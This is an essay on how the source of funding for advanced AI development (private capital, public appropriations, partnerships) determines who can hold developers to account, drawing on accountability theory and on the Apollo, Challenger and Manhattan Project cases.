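# How the funding source of advanced AI development changes who it must answer to

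## Who pays for advanced AI, and what it means to answer to someone

In the United States, private companies pay for almost all the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier AI developers, the companies and public bodies that train the most capable models of their time, need enormous data centres. The money comes from investors, suppliers and customers, or from the other businesses of a parent company such as Google. The federal government pays for AI research, buys AI products and is asking Congress for money to build computing facilities for the military.

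Funding sources matter for safety because a funder may be able to question a developer and insist on safety measures. These are steps that lower the risk of serious harm but take money or time, such as testing, delays, restrictions or outside inspections. A funder's power to insist on them depends on the terms on which it pays. A legislature that votes on a programme's budget every year has a lot of power, at least on paper, while someone who buys a few shares on the stock exchange has almost none on their own.

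### The sums in 2026

The four biggest spenders are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up what they expected to spend in 2026 on buildings, machines and other long-lived equipment, and got $720 billion to $740 billion. Amazon's share is about $220 billion, Google's $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft's about $170 billion and Meta's $135 billion to $145 billion. In the third quarter, the four spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year before. These figures cover all such spending, so some of the money has nothing to do with AI.

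Amazon is already spending more cash than its business brings in. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion within a year. A company that builds data centres out of its own profits can decide on them more or less alone. When profits don't cover the cost, it has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, and the lenders or new shareholders may want something in return.

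OpenAI and Anthropic have no rich parent company and rely much more on outsiders. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, announced a funding round of $122 billion in committed capital, at a valuation of $852 billion. The round equals about five years of revenue at the $2 billion a month OpenAI reported. Amazon, the chip designer NVIDIA and the Japanese investment group SoftBank anchored it, Microsoft took part again, and individual investors put in more than $3 billion through their banks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds at about $119.5 billion, including a private sale to suppliers and partners. It was the largest first sale of shares on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The rocket company SpaceX had set the previous record in June,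 with about $75 billion.

Federal spending on AI research is tiny beside these sums. The *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a yearly report to Congress from the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy, lists AI programmes and the AI portion of other computing research separately. Together these come to about $3.9 billion for fiscal year 2024, an estimated $4.2 billion for 2025 and just over $2.8 billion in the president's request for 2026, which would be a cut of about a third. Congress sets the final budget, and the council notes that spending in high-priority areas tends to exceed the request. The four technology companies plan to spend more in 2026 than 170 times the federal figure for 2025. The comparison is rough because research grants and data centres are different things, but no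 adjustment would bring the two figures close.

Some newer federal plans are larger. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that the White House has promised $5 billion for AI in science. The money will come from existing agencies' budgets, while overall federal research funding declines in 2027. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports that the military's 2027 request includes $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, a programme that had no funding in the previous two years.

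The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. NIST plans to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in 2027, according to its *Budget updates and discussion* (2026). The four technology companies plan to spend $28 million about every twenty minutes in 2026.

### Three ways of paying

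An appropriation is money that a legislature votes for a public purpose. The US Congress first passes a law authorising a programme, then appropriates money for it, usually one year at a time. It funded NASA's Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, in this way. Because the money runs out, officials have to come back and ask for more, and legislators use the occasion to question them. This checking is called oversight, and legislatures do it through hearings, audits, reports and inspectors.

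Congress does not always approve public money yearly, though. The military's AI infrastructure request relies entirely on mandatory funds from a reconciliation bill, a special budget law, rather than on the annual spending bills. Congress would approve that money once, so the department would have less reason to come back and explain itself.

In a public-private partnership, government and companies share the costs and usually some of the decisions. The best-known case in the computer industry is SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers that the federal government helped fund from the late 1980s. Because the government pays part of the cost, it can expect to be heard. But the companies can threaten to leave, and they often know more about the technology than officials do.

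Private capital means shares, loans and the retained profits of a company or its parent. An investor's rights come from company law and any contract the investor signed, and they vary widely. A company can issue several classes of shares with different voting and profit rights, so one class may carry many votes and another none. A pension fund with a billion dollars in non-voting shares can do little except keep or sell them.

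Governments also buy AI and sometimes take shares in AI companies, which gives them a customer's or a shareholder's rights on top of their public powers. Laws, however, bind a developer no matter who pays.

### The parts of accountability

People often use "accountability" as a loose word for good conduct. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about the institutions of the European Union, gives it a narrower meaning that one can check case by case. For Bovens it is a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify what it has done, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences. Applied to AI, the relation has five parts:

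- a developer, whose conduct is at issue;
- a particular body that it answers to, such as a legislative committee, a court, a regulator or a board of directors;
- information, which the developer has an obligation to give, including its reasons;
- questioning, in which the body can challenge the information or the conduct and reach a verdict;
- consequences, which may follow from that verdict.

Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include the possibility of a sanction. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require a possible sanction, arguing that without it an actor is only handing over information and has committed itself to nothing. The sanction does not have to be formal, and nobody has to actually impose it. It can be a fine, a veto over the actor's decisions, or damage to a career from a bad televised hearing.

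The body that asks the questions can also be different from the one that imposes consequences. Bovens's example is the audit office, which can expose waste but usually cannot make anyone stop it. Parliament reads the audit and puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency. This matters for AI because the people best able to judge a safety test seldom control the money. A technical inspectorate with no powers can still be part of a working system if its findings reach someone who can act on them.

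A developer can be accountable to a body that doesn't fund it, as companies are to courts. Funding is therefore one source of accountability among several, and it tends to produce accountability for money. An investor, for example, may have the right to inspect a developer's accounts but not its safety tests. The word "accountability" grew out of bookkeeping. Bovens traces its roots to 1085, when William I required the landowners of England to declare their possessions to royal agents.

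Transparency and consultation resemble accountability but fall outside the definition. A developer that publishes a long report on the risks of a new model helps anyone who wants to hold it to account, but publication alone gives no particular body the standing to question the report. Asking the public or outside experts for their views before a decision may improve it, but Bovens classes this as participation, because accountability concerns past conduct. He adds that accountability can also affect conduct in advance, since an actor who expects hard questions later may behave differently now. Because the worst accidents with advanced AI might be irreversible, most of the value of accountability lies in this effect, which exists only if the developer believes that the questions will come and that its answers will have consequences.

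A congressional hearing in 2026 shows that a body can have the right to question an official without getting the information it asks for or controlling the money. Scientific American reported that members of the House science committee asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in research grants that the National Science Foundation had held up, and about gaps between planned and actual spending. Kratsios said he was not aware of the details. The committee writes authorising laws and does not provide the money, so any financial penalty would have to come through other members of Congress.

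### Why developers heed those who pay

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes the obligation to explain oneself as formal, moral or practical. Funders often rely on the practical kind. Even if no law or contract requires a developer to discuss its safety plans with an investor, the developer will probably do so if it needs the investor's money next year.

Resource dependence theory holds that an organisation heeds those who control what it cannot replace. Its dependence on a supplier grows with the importance of the resource, the supplier's freedom to give or withhold it, and the lack of other sources. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) argued that outside constraints do much to shape what an organisation does, and that control depends on how concentrated resources are and how easily the organisation can find them. One of their two case studies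 dealt with American defence contractors, which are private companies subject to government control.

Managers can also work to reduce a company's dependence on others. OpenAI said in its funding announcement that it had moved beyond a small number of core providers over the previous 15 months. It now rents computing from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google, and gets or plans to get chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Amazon, Cerebras and a joint project with Broadcom. OpenAI gave scale and reliability as its reasons, which are credible, but the arrangement also makes most of these suppliers easier to replace and so less able to make demands. NVIDIA is the exception, because OpenAI trains its models on NVIDIA's chips and mostly runs them on those chips too. Chip makers also depend on their large customers, because they would lose sales by cutting one off.

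*More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) took up the criticism that the theory had become "little more than an appealing metaphor", a complaint that goes back to Pfeffer's own introduction to a 2003 reissue of the book. The criticism has some force here, because knowing that a developer depends on its investors does not tell us how dependent it must be for them to obtain a costly safety measure.

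In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation that disappoints them. They can leave, as customers do when they change supplier and investors do when they sell, which he called exit. Or they can stay and complain, vote or lobby for change, which he called voice. Managers pay more attention to complaints from people who could leave. But where leaving is easy, few people bother to argue, and those who care most about quality are often the first to go.

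Hirschman's starting example was the Nigerian railway, which kept giving poor service while its customers moved their goods to lorries. The customers most likely to fight for improvement had gone, and losing their business did not alarm the managers, because the public treasury covered the deficit. Investors who worry about AI safety face a similar problem. If they sell their shares on the stock exchange, people who worry less will buy them, so the company loses its critics without losing any money.

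Exit can still hurt a company when many investors sell at once. Chittum reported that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% in a day in October 2026, wiping out $500 billion of market value. Alphabet lost no cash, but a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares. Investors were upset that revenue and earnings fell short of forecasts and that the search business was growing more slowly, not about safety.

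### A test of leverage

Leverage is the ability to make a developer accept a measure it would not choose, because refusing would cost it more. A simple piece of arithmetic makes the idea definite enough to use. It is a simplification, and nobody should expect to measure its terms exactly. Suppose that a funder asks for a safety measure that would cost the developer an amount C. The developer accepts if

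d × p × (F − R) > C

In this expression, d is the chance that the funder notices a refusal, and p is the chance that it withdraws its money if it notices. F is the money at stake, and R is the part the developer could replace from other sources, so the developer loses F − R if the funder withdraws. The expected cost of refusing is therefore dp(F − R), which the developer weighs against C, the cost of agreeing.

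A hypothetical laboratory's main funder wants it to run a programme of tests costing $300 million. The funder provides $5 billion, of which the laboratory could replace $1 billion. There is a 50% chance that the funder would notice a refusal (d = 0.5), and a 40% chance that it would then withdraw (p = 0.4). The expected cost of refusing is 0.5 × 0.4 × $4 billion, or $800 million, which is more than the tests cost, so the laboratory runs them. If the same demand came from a funder that provides $200 million, none of it replaceable, the expected cost of refusing would be 0.5 × 0.4 × $200 million, or $40 million, and the laboratory would decline. The table shows three variations on the large funder, each changing one quantity.

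| Invented funder | F | R | d | p | Expected cost of refusing | Does the laboratory accept a $300 million measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $5 billion | $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.4 | $800 million | Yes |
| Small | $200 million | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $40 million | No |
| Large, but easy to replace | $5 billion | $4 billion | 0.5 | 0.4 | $200 million | No |
| Large, but seldom checks | $5 billion | $1 billion | 0.1 | 0.4 | $160 million | No |
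| Large, but hardly ever withdraws | $5 billion | $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.02 | $40 million | No |

A large sum is therefore not enough. The funder in the last row has put in 25 times as much as the small one and has the same influence over the tests. Some funders, though, are too small for better rights to help. Even if the $200 million funder noticed every refusal and always withdrew, the laboratory would lose only $200 million, less than the tests cost. Such a funder could obtain a cheaper measure or join with others. Expected losses add up, so with ten funders of that size, all equally likely to notice and leave, the laboratory's expected loss from refusing would be $400 million.

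F covers only money that the funder has yet to pay or could take back. An investor who has paid in full with no right to a refund has nothing left to withdraw, however much they invested. Yearly appropriations and staged payments keep F high throughout a project, while a single non-refundable payment at the start reduces it to zero.

The arithmetic assumes the laboratory is indifferent to risk, but one that would go bankrupt without the $4 billion would pay far more than $800 million to avoid the risk of losing it. It also leaves out rights that don't depend on withdrawing money, such as a vote to replace the directors. And a developer may well adopt a measure because its own staff think it right, in which case nobody needs leverage.

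A funder that wants results quickly is unlikely to punish a developer for skipping a test, whatever its contract says, so its p is close to zero. There are reasons to think that many funders of AI are like this. OpenAI announced in a heading that it had raised $122 billion "to accelerate the next phase of AI". Public funders use similar language. NIST's plan for CAISI lists accelerating AI innovation as a purpose of the extra money. Headings and budget slides are weak evidence of what a funder would do after a serious warning, but these don't suggest much willingness to accept delay.

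Leverage can also work against safety. Suppose that the invented laboratory has decided to hold back a new model for six months of further tests, but its large funder wants the model on sale at once. The threat of withdrawal that encouraged testing now discourages it, probably more strongly. A skipped test may never be discovered, but everyone can see a missed launch date, so d rises from 0.5 to nearly 1. This doubles the expected cost of defying the funder to about $1.6 billion, and the laboratory will give up the delay unless it values the six months of testing at more than that.

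## Public appropriation: how Apollo answered to Congress

In the 1960s NASA had no shareholders and no rich parent company. Nearly all of Apollo's money came from Congress, which voted on the funding every year and could have ended it. In the leverage formula, F was very large and R was close to zero. If annual public funding gives a legislature leverage over safety, Apollo is where that leverage should have appeared.

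Apollo cost about $25 billion at the prices of the time. NASA's share of federal spending rose from about 3.5% in 1964 to a peak of 4.4% in 1966, then fell to 2.3% in 1969, the year of the first landing. According to *Searching for Order*, a chapter of NASA's history of Apollo, the agency's head, James Webb, knew that its money and staff would probably peak in 1965 and 1966. He and his colleagues spent six months of each year justifying their needs to Congress and the president's budget office.

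### The yearly cycle

The US Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". Congress can therefore refuse an agency money or set the terms on which the agency gets it, as *The Appropriations Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) explains.

The cycle begins when the president sends Congress a budget request, in late winter or early spring, and each agency follows with a detailed justification. Committees that specialise in a subject, such as space, write the authorising laws, while the Appropriations Committees of the House and Senate write the spending bills, normally twelve a year. Their subcommittees hold hearings and draft the bills from spring through summer, and the full chambers vote from late summer onwards, often after the new fiscal year has begun on 1 October. To keep agencies open in the meantime, Congress commonly passes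 a stopgap law at the end of September, as the service's *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* describes.

For fiscal 1968, Congress first authorised $4.87 billion for NASA, just over half of it for Apollo (*Public Law 90-67*, 1967). It then appropriated $511.1 million less than the president requested, though only about $50 million of the cut fell on Apollo, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968).

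Congress can attach conditions to the money in several ways. The 1967 law barred NASA from spending on any programme that Congress had deleted from the request, or spending more than the authorised sum, unless it first explained why in writing to both space committees. NASA then had to wait 30 days or get word that neither committee objected. The Supreme Court has upheld such "report-and-wait" rules. In 1983 it struck down a stronger device, the legislative veto, which let one chamber or a committee block an agency's action without passing a law. Congress has still enacted hundreds of these vetoes since then, according to the service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). It keeps an effective veto over many decisions partly because agencies will need money from the same committees next year.

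A "limitation" forbids an agency to use its money for a named purpose. A "rider" adds a new rule on an unrelated subject to a spending bill, and it can apply to private companies that receive none of the money. In 2006 Congress used the Department of Homeland Security's spending bill to order security rules for high-risk chemical plants. The department had six months to issue standards requiring plants to assess their weak points and write security plans. A legislature could likewise use a rider to order a regulator to write safety rules for private data centres or AI models that it does not fund.

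The Appropriations Committees give agencies many instructions that never become law, in reports published with their bills. For instance, the Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* directs the Justice Department to keep telling its lawyers that fines can go into a fund for crime victims. Such directives don't bind an agency as a statute does, but agencies generally follow them. The political scientist Richard Fenno wrote in 1966 that committees expect agencies to take them "almost as seriously" as the law, a remark repeated in *Appropriations Report Language* (2023). Congress can also write a report's terms into the statute by reference. For a spending act of January 2026, it instead gave the explanatory statement the weaker standing of a formal agreement between the two chambers (Congressional Record, 2026).

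After the money is spent, Congress checks how it was used by calling officials to hearings and requiring written reports from agencies. In 2017 and 2018, it enacted 3,359 reporting requirements. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, examines whether programmes meet their goals and obey the rules. Inspectors general do similar work inside the agencies, under a law that Congress passed in 1978, after Apollo had ended. Agencies also audit themselves, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they sometimes treat the results as drafts for internal decisions and keep them from Congress. NASA's reluctance to share an internal review was central to the dispute over the Apollo fire.

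### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two styles of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative to find and deter violations, as it does in the yearly budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek remedies from the agency, the courts or Congress. Legislators then respond to complaints instead of searching everywhere for problems themselves. In 2014, for example, Congress opened wide-ranging investigations and passed a law after journalists and an inspector general reported long waits at veterans' hospitals, where some patients had died while on the waiting lists.

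McCubbins and Schwartz were answering critics who thought Congress neglected oversight because it patrolled so little. If alarms work, Congress may be in control even when it is quiet. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, pointed out that the people who raise alarms are those a decision helps or hurts, so Congress can't simply believe them. These people usually have more extreme preferences than legislators, who have to please many constituents at once. Bawn was commenting on a model by Arthur Lupia and McCubbins in which Congress has reason to trust a report if the informant gave something up to make it, would suffer for lying, or is known to want what Congress wants.

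A fourth reason is that the informant can point to something Congress can check, such as a document. This matters when the technology is secret or very technical, because routine checks by non-specialists are unlikely to find the problem and few outsiders can see enough to report it. Legislators then depend on insiders and on journalists who talk to them.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in Florida, in their spacecraft on top of its rocket. Pure oxygen filled the cabin at slightly more than normal air pressure. At 6:31 in the evening they reported a fire, which used up the oxygen in about 25 seconds. All three men died from breathing toxic gases. The hatch opened inwards, so the pressure of the fire held it shut, and removing it took at least 90 seconds even in the best conditions. The ground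 crew took about five minutes to open it. The first firemen arrived after almost nine minutes and the first doctor after about twelve.

Webb appointed a review board the same day. Six of its eight members worked for NASA, including the chairman and the astronaut Frank Borman, because Webb wanted people who already knew the spacecraft. The Senate space committee announced its own review the next day but told its staff not to impede NASA's, so in effect Congress let the agency investigate itself first. The board set up 21 panels, ran many tests and reported on 9 April. The committee heard witnesses on seven days between February and May, including Webb, the board and the president of North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft. The senators later judged the board's work thorough and objective, citing its criticism of NASA's own management as evidence.

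The board concluded that an electrical arc near the floor had probably started the fire. It found poorly protected wiring, weak quality control and too much combustible material in the cabin. Investigators who took the spacecraft apart also found a wrench socket left inside. The board called the test conditions "extremely hazardous", but nobody at NASA or the company had classified the test as dangerous, so no rescue team stood ready. NASA had already commissioned research on fires in oxygen-rich air. The Senate committee attributed the mistake to overconfidence among hundreds of trained people, including astronauts, after a long run of successful tests and flights with pure oxygen.

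Better oversight from Congress probably would not have caught this error. The hazard was technical, the specialists had missed it, and no informant was trying to raise it with Congress. But the senators discovered that NASA had known for more than a year about serious problems at the company and had not told them.

### The Phillips Report

Major General Samuel Phillips, who directed the Apollo programme, took a team to North American Aviation in late 1965 because its work was late and over budget. The company was building the astronauts' command module and the second stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. In what became known as the *Phillips Report* (1965), his team found that the company's cost estimate for the rocket stages had more than tripled and that the first spacecraft meant to carry a crew was more than a year late. NASA's inspectors kept finding faults that the company's own inspectors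 had missed. Phillips wrote to the company's president, J. L. Atwood, that he was "definitely not satisfied", and asked him to say by the end of January 1966 what the company would do about it.

This was accountability in Bovens's sense, with NASA as the questioner. Atwood formed a group of senior executives to carry out the recommendations, and NASA later testified that the company had responded well. But NASA hadn't told Congress, whose money it was spending, about the report. According to NASA's archive, even Webb apparently didn't know the report existed.

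Congress learned of the Phillips report from an outside tip. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, ABC News reporter Jules Bergman telephoned the staff director of the Senate committee off the record and urged the committee to read it. Senator Walter Mondale then asked NASA about the report in a hearing on 27 February 1967, and one official replied, "I know of no unusual General Phillips report." In April Atwood told a House subcommittee that Phillips had not given the company a copy of any report, but by May both NASA and the company were discussing it in detail. Mondale wrote that the committee had first obtained the text from an unofficial source. The text refers to itself as a report at least ten times, but he wrote that witnesses had performed a "semantic waltz" over whether it was a report or only notes.

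NASA had a case for confidentiality, since contractors may be less frank with a customer who passes every criticism to legislators and the press. Time's *Space* reported that Webb refused several times to discuss a harsh staff report in open session. The Senate committee accepted that many details should stay private but held that this did not justify keeping a serious situation from the committee. Mondale complained more broadly that NASA gave Congress too much engineering detail and too little information about policy and management. That would explain how the agency could spend half of every year answering questions and still leave Congress uninformed.

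It is unclear whether the astronauts would have lived if Congress had seen the Phillips report in 1966. NASA testified that the findings had nothing to do with the fire, and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center agrees that the report had little direct bearing on it. Two Republican senators, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, were less sure, because the burned spacecraft had been on the production line when Phillips's team visited, several of the team's criticisms resembled those of the review board, and nobody had determined the exact source of the fire. They didn't claim that the problems Phillips's team found had caused the fire.

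On this narrow point, NASA has the stronger evidence. Phillips complained mostly about delays, costs and management. Better workmanship might have prevented a spark, but it would not have changed the cabin's oxygen atmosphere or the hatch. Legislators who read the report in 1966 might even have pressed NASA to hurry the company up. Brooke and Percy's other worry, that the company's failings might never have come to light without the disaster, is harder to answer.

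The two senators also asked why the company had performed so badly for so long. They wrote that the company might have felt NASA had no alternative after signing the contract. NASA was paying North American about $2.8 billion for its work on Apollo, according to Time, but could not replace the company without losing years. The company could therefore discount the threat of losing the contract, so p in the leverage formula was low. Congress was in much the same position with NASA. It had backed a landing before 1970, no other agency could deliver one, and cancelling the programme would have hurt Congress as well as NASA.

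Brooke and Percy proposed fixed rules for when NASA had to notify Congress, so that the agency would have less room to decide what was serious. NASA would report any contract above about $20 million that it expected to run 15% over its cost, any contractor that missed more than five major deadlines in a year, and any special review like Phillips's. Brooke and Percy offered these numbers only as a starting point. Such rules would raise d, the chance that a funder notices trouble, without requiring legislators to read everything. A similar rule for AI might require a publicly funded developer to report every test in which a model crossed a set threshold of dangerous capability, whatever the developer thought of the result.

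### What changed after the fire

NASA restricted combustible material in the cabin, a change that the Senate committee ranked above every other improvement. It also developed a quick-opening hatch, provided for a fire extinguisher and emergency oxygen, and modified the spacecraft so that it could use air on the launch pad. It set up a flight safety office independent of the managers responsible for flights. From then on it treated every test in pure oxygen as hazardous.

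NASA had planned the first crewed flight for February 1967, but it slipped by 17 or 18 months. NASA's estimate for the whole of Apollo rose by $472 million, or about 2%, from $22.718 billion to $23.190 billion, mostly because the schedule stretched. Webb told the senators in November 1967 that the redesigned capsule drew partly on knowledge that NASA already had when the fire killed three people. NASA had not used it earlier because that would have meant a "major change in the whole schedule".

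The committee found no fault with the delay and wrote that safety must come first, even if target dates slipped. On the same page it said that missing the 1969 date would be "regrettable", and that a programme without a deadline would take ever more time and money. Both positions are reasonable, but a manager at NASA could have read them as permission to keep hurrying. Brooke and Percy wrote more plainly that a landing in the 1970s would be no disaster if safety was the reason, and that the country would support it.

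Congress also used the authorisation law of August 1967 to create a permanent safety body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. The panel could have up to nine members, no more than four of them from NASA, serving six-year terms. It was to review safety studies and plans and advise on hazards and on whether safety standards were adequate. But under section 6 of the law, NASA's head appointed the members and received their advice, and the panel reviewed only what others referred to it. It had no power to stop a flight, and the section did not require it to report to Congress. The panel was therefore a weak remedy for NASA's having kept bad news from Congress.

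NASA's safety panel survived the resignation of all nine members in 2003. Universe Today's *NASA Safety Panel Resigns* reported that they left after the space shuttle Columbia broke up, killing its seven astronauts, and accident investigators and members of Congress criticised the panel. The panel now reports to Congress as well as to NASA, and NASA has announced a public meeting for 31 August 2026. Reporting to Congress matters more than the panel's size, because it lets the panel warn the people who control NASA's money.

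### Challenger and the costs of answering to many masters

More questions from Congress don't always make engineering safer. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing seven people, because rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching, but the company's managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice.

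A presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, concentrated on technical and managerial causes. Romzek and Dubnick (1987), in *Accountability in the Public Sector*, thought this too narrow and looked at the demands on NASA from outside. They sorted accountability into four types, according to whether control comes from inside or outside the agency and how tight it is:

- bureaucratic, in which superiors closely supervise their subordinates;
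- legal, in which an outside body imposes rules or contracts and checks that the agency keeps to them;
- professional, in which managers defer to the judgement of expert staff;
- political, in which the agency tries to satisfy constituents such as legislators, the president and the public.

Each type of accountability is legitimate, but they compete for attention. Romzek and Dubnick argued that NASA had relied on professional accountability in the 1960s, and that its later pursuit of political and bureaucratic accountability distracted it from this strength. An agency that must please its funders has reasons to promise frequent flights, and supervisors who must deliver those flights have reasons to discourage an engineer who wants to delay a launch. Romzek and Dubnick thought the reforms after the accident were as likely to worsen NASA's difficulties as to improve its performance, because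 they moved the agency still further from its earlier professional approach.

The argument fits the night before the Challenger launch well, but it relies on a single case and gives a flattering picture of the 1960s system, under which the Apollo fire happened. Professional judgement failed in 1967 because nobody saw the danger, and the experts shared the false confidence. In 1986 some engineers did see the danger, but managers overruled them. Outside reviewers could have helped in 1967 by asking naive questions about oxygen. In 1986 the engineers needed protection from managers with a schedule to keep.

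Seventeen years after Challenger, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) put part of the blame for the Columbia accident on NASA's funders. It said that NASA had not created all of its constraints, and that the White House and Congress must recognise the role of their own decisions. Congress can impose a safety measure in one clause and undermine it in another by paying for less time or demanding more flights.

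### Public money for AI

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the main American programme of public AI research, by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it to apply AI to scientific problems. By October 2026 it had chosen 297 projects in its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That month's awards included $159 million for second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

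The mission's director, Darío Gil, has spent months asking Congress for more money, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). As with Apollo, Congress is dealing with an official who needs its money. Legislators could ask which projects involve dangerous capabilities and make funding depend on outside tests or on triggers like Brooke and Percy's. But their power would extend only to the programme. The mission gives out research awards and is a small customer or partner for the companies that train the strongest models, so those companies could carry on without it.

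Congress has already made some demands about advanced AI in the laws that authorise programmes. The defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the most advanced AI systems, including their risks, and to report its findings to Congress. Most of the conditions Congress attached to Apollo were also demands for information.

CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, depends on the yearly bill that also funds NASA. The Senate committee proposed $24.9 billion for NASA in fiscal 2027, according to its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is almost 900 times the $28 million that NIST plans for CAISI. CAISI has one advantage over the Apollo review board, since it doesn't work for the developers whose models it tests. Congress can summon CAISI's officials, fund more tests and ask for the results. Appropriations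 don't give Congress similar power over the developers, because they don't need the money.

A government that pays for training a model offers a closer parallel to Apollo. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer. They published its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), training data and methods, so outsiders can examine it far more closely than a commercial model. This makes fire alarms easier to raise, because a researcher in any country can find a fault and show others how to reproduce it. The Swiss parliament can take up such findings when it votes on the universities' funding. But Apertus was much weaker than the best commercial models of its time, so its makers faced few of the hard choices about delay or secrecy that would test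 the arrangement.

### When the executive withholds the money

Congress's control through appropriations depends on agencies spending the money. President Nixon refused to spend large sums in the early 1970s, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which requires a president who wants to cancel an appropriation to ask Congress. The president may hold the money back for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress doesn't agree, the agency must make the money available. The head of the Government Accountability Office reports violations to Congress and can sue for the money's release.

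If the president asks Congress to cancel funding less than 45 days before the fiscal year ends, the money can expire while Congress is still entitled to consider the request. The Trump administration did this in August 2025 with about $4.9 billion of foreign aid, and the Supreme Court let it keep withholding most of the money while a lawsuit continued. Science funding has had similar trouble, and the House held a hearing on nearly $1 billion of delayed research grants.

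Congress tried to protect its control over spending in the 2026 spending laws. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research group critical of the administration's budget policy, found that the safeguards were mostly narrow and limited to particular agencies, and that their effectiveness was unclear. Legislators could write stricter terms, but they would still depend on the executive branch to obey them or on courts to act before the money expired.

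A president who withholds appropriated money weakens some of Congress's powers more than others. A ban on using funds for some purpose still works, because an official who defies it has to spend money that the law forbids them to spend. An instruction to do something, such as hire inspectors or run tests, fails as soon as the money stops. Most safety measures are instructions of this kind. Congress could vote to more than double CAISI's budget, and a president who disliked the agency's findings could hold back the increase until the year ended. A sensible head of CAISI would then listen more to the White House than to the committee that voted for the money.

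## When the government builds the technology and inspects itself

Congress can use its control of public money only if it knows what the money is for. NASA held back bad news about Apollo, but it had to explain the programme to legislators every year. Two decades earlier, the Army had built the atomic bomb with public money, and most of the legislators who voted for that money did not know what it was for. The agencies that inherited the bomb factories set and enforced their own safety rules, with no independent inspector until Congress created one in 1988. If the US government ever takes over the training of the most advanced AI, it could explain the work to Congress every year, as NASA did, or keep most legislators uninformed and inspect itself, as happened with the bomb.

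### Hiding the Manhattan Project from Congress

The Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942 and had spent about $2.2 billion on it by the end of the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts that House and Senate leaders helped hide the money in appropriations bills and told other members that it was for the war effort and could not be questioned. In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million, roughly $12 billion in today's money, through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

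Robert Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* describes how the War Department funded the atomic bomb project. Patterson, the under secretary, wrote it on 25 February 1945, about five months before the first atomic test. The money came partly from the budget of the Army's Corps of Engineers and partly from "Expediting Production", a budget line that Patterson supervised. When the department needed more, he and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, told legislators off the record in closed sessions that a secret project made the large sums necessary, and described it only in general terms. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had talked to the Speaker and other leaders "a year or so ago", at least a year after the Army had taken over the project.

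Two weeks before he wrote, Patterson had asked a House subcommittee for permission to move other War Department money into Expediting Production. He told its members that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, that the president had ordered it, and that it was very important to winning the war. He declined to answer several of their questions, and they did not object.

Many legislators knew that the Manhattan Project was large, because it employed 120,000 people and constituents passed on stories of waste and expensive housing. A Senate committee under Harry Truman, which investigated wartime spending, decided to visit the plant at Pasco in Washington state. The War Department refused, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the inquiry. Truman became vice president in January 1945 but learned about the bomb only after Roosevelt's death made him president that April.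 A large AI project could be hidden in a similar way, since people can see a data centre from the road without knowing which model is training inside it or how that model did in its safety tests.

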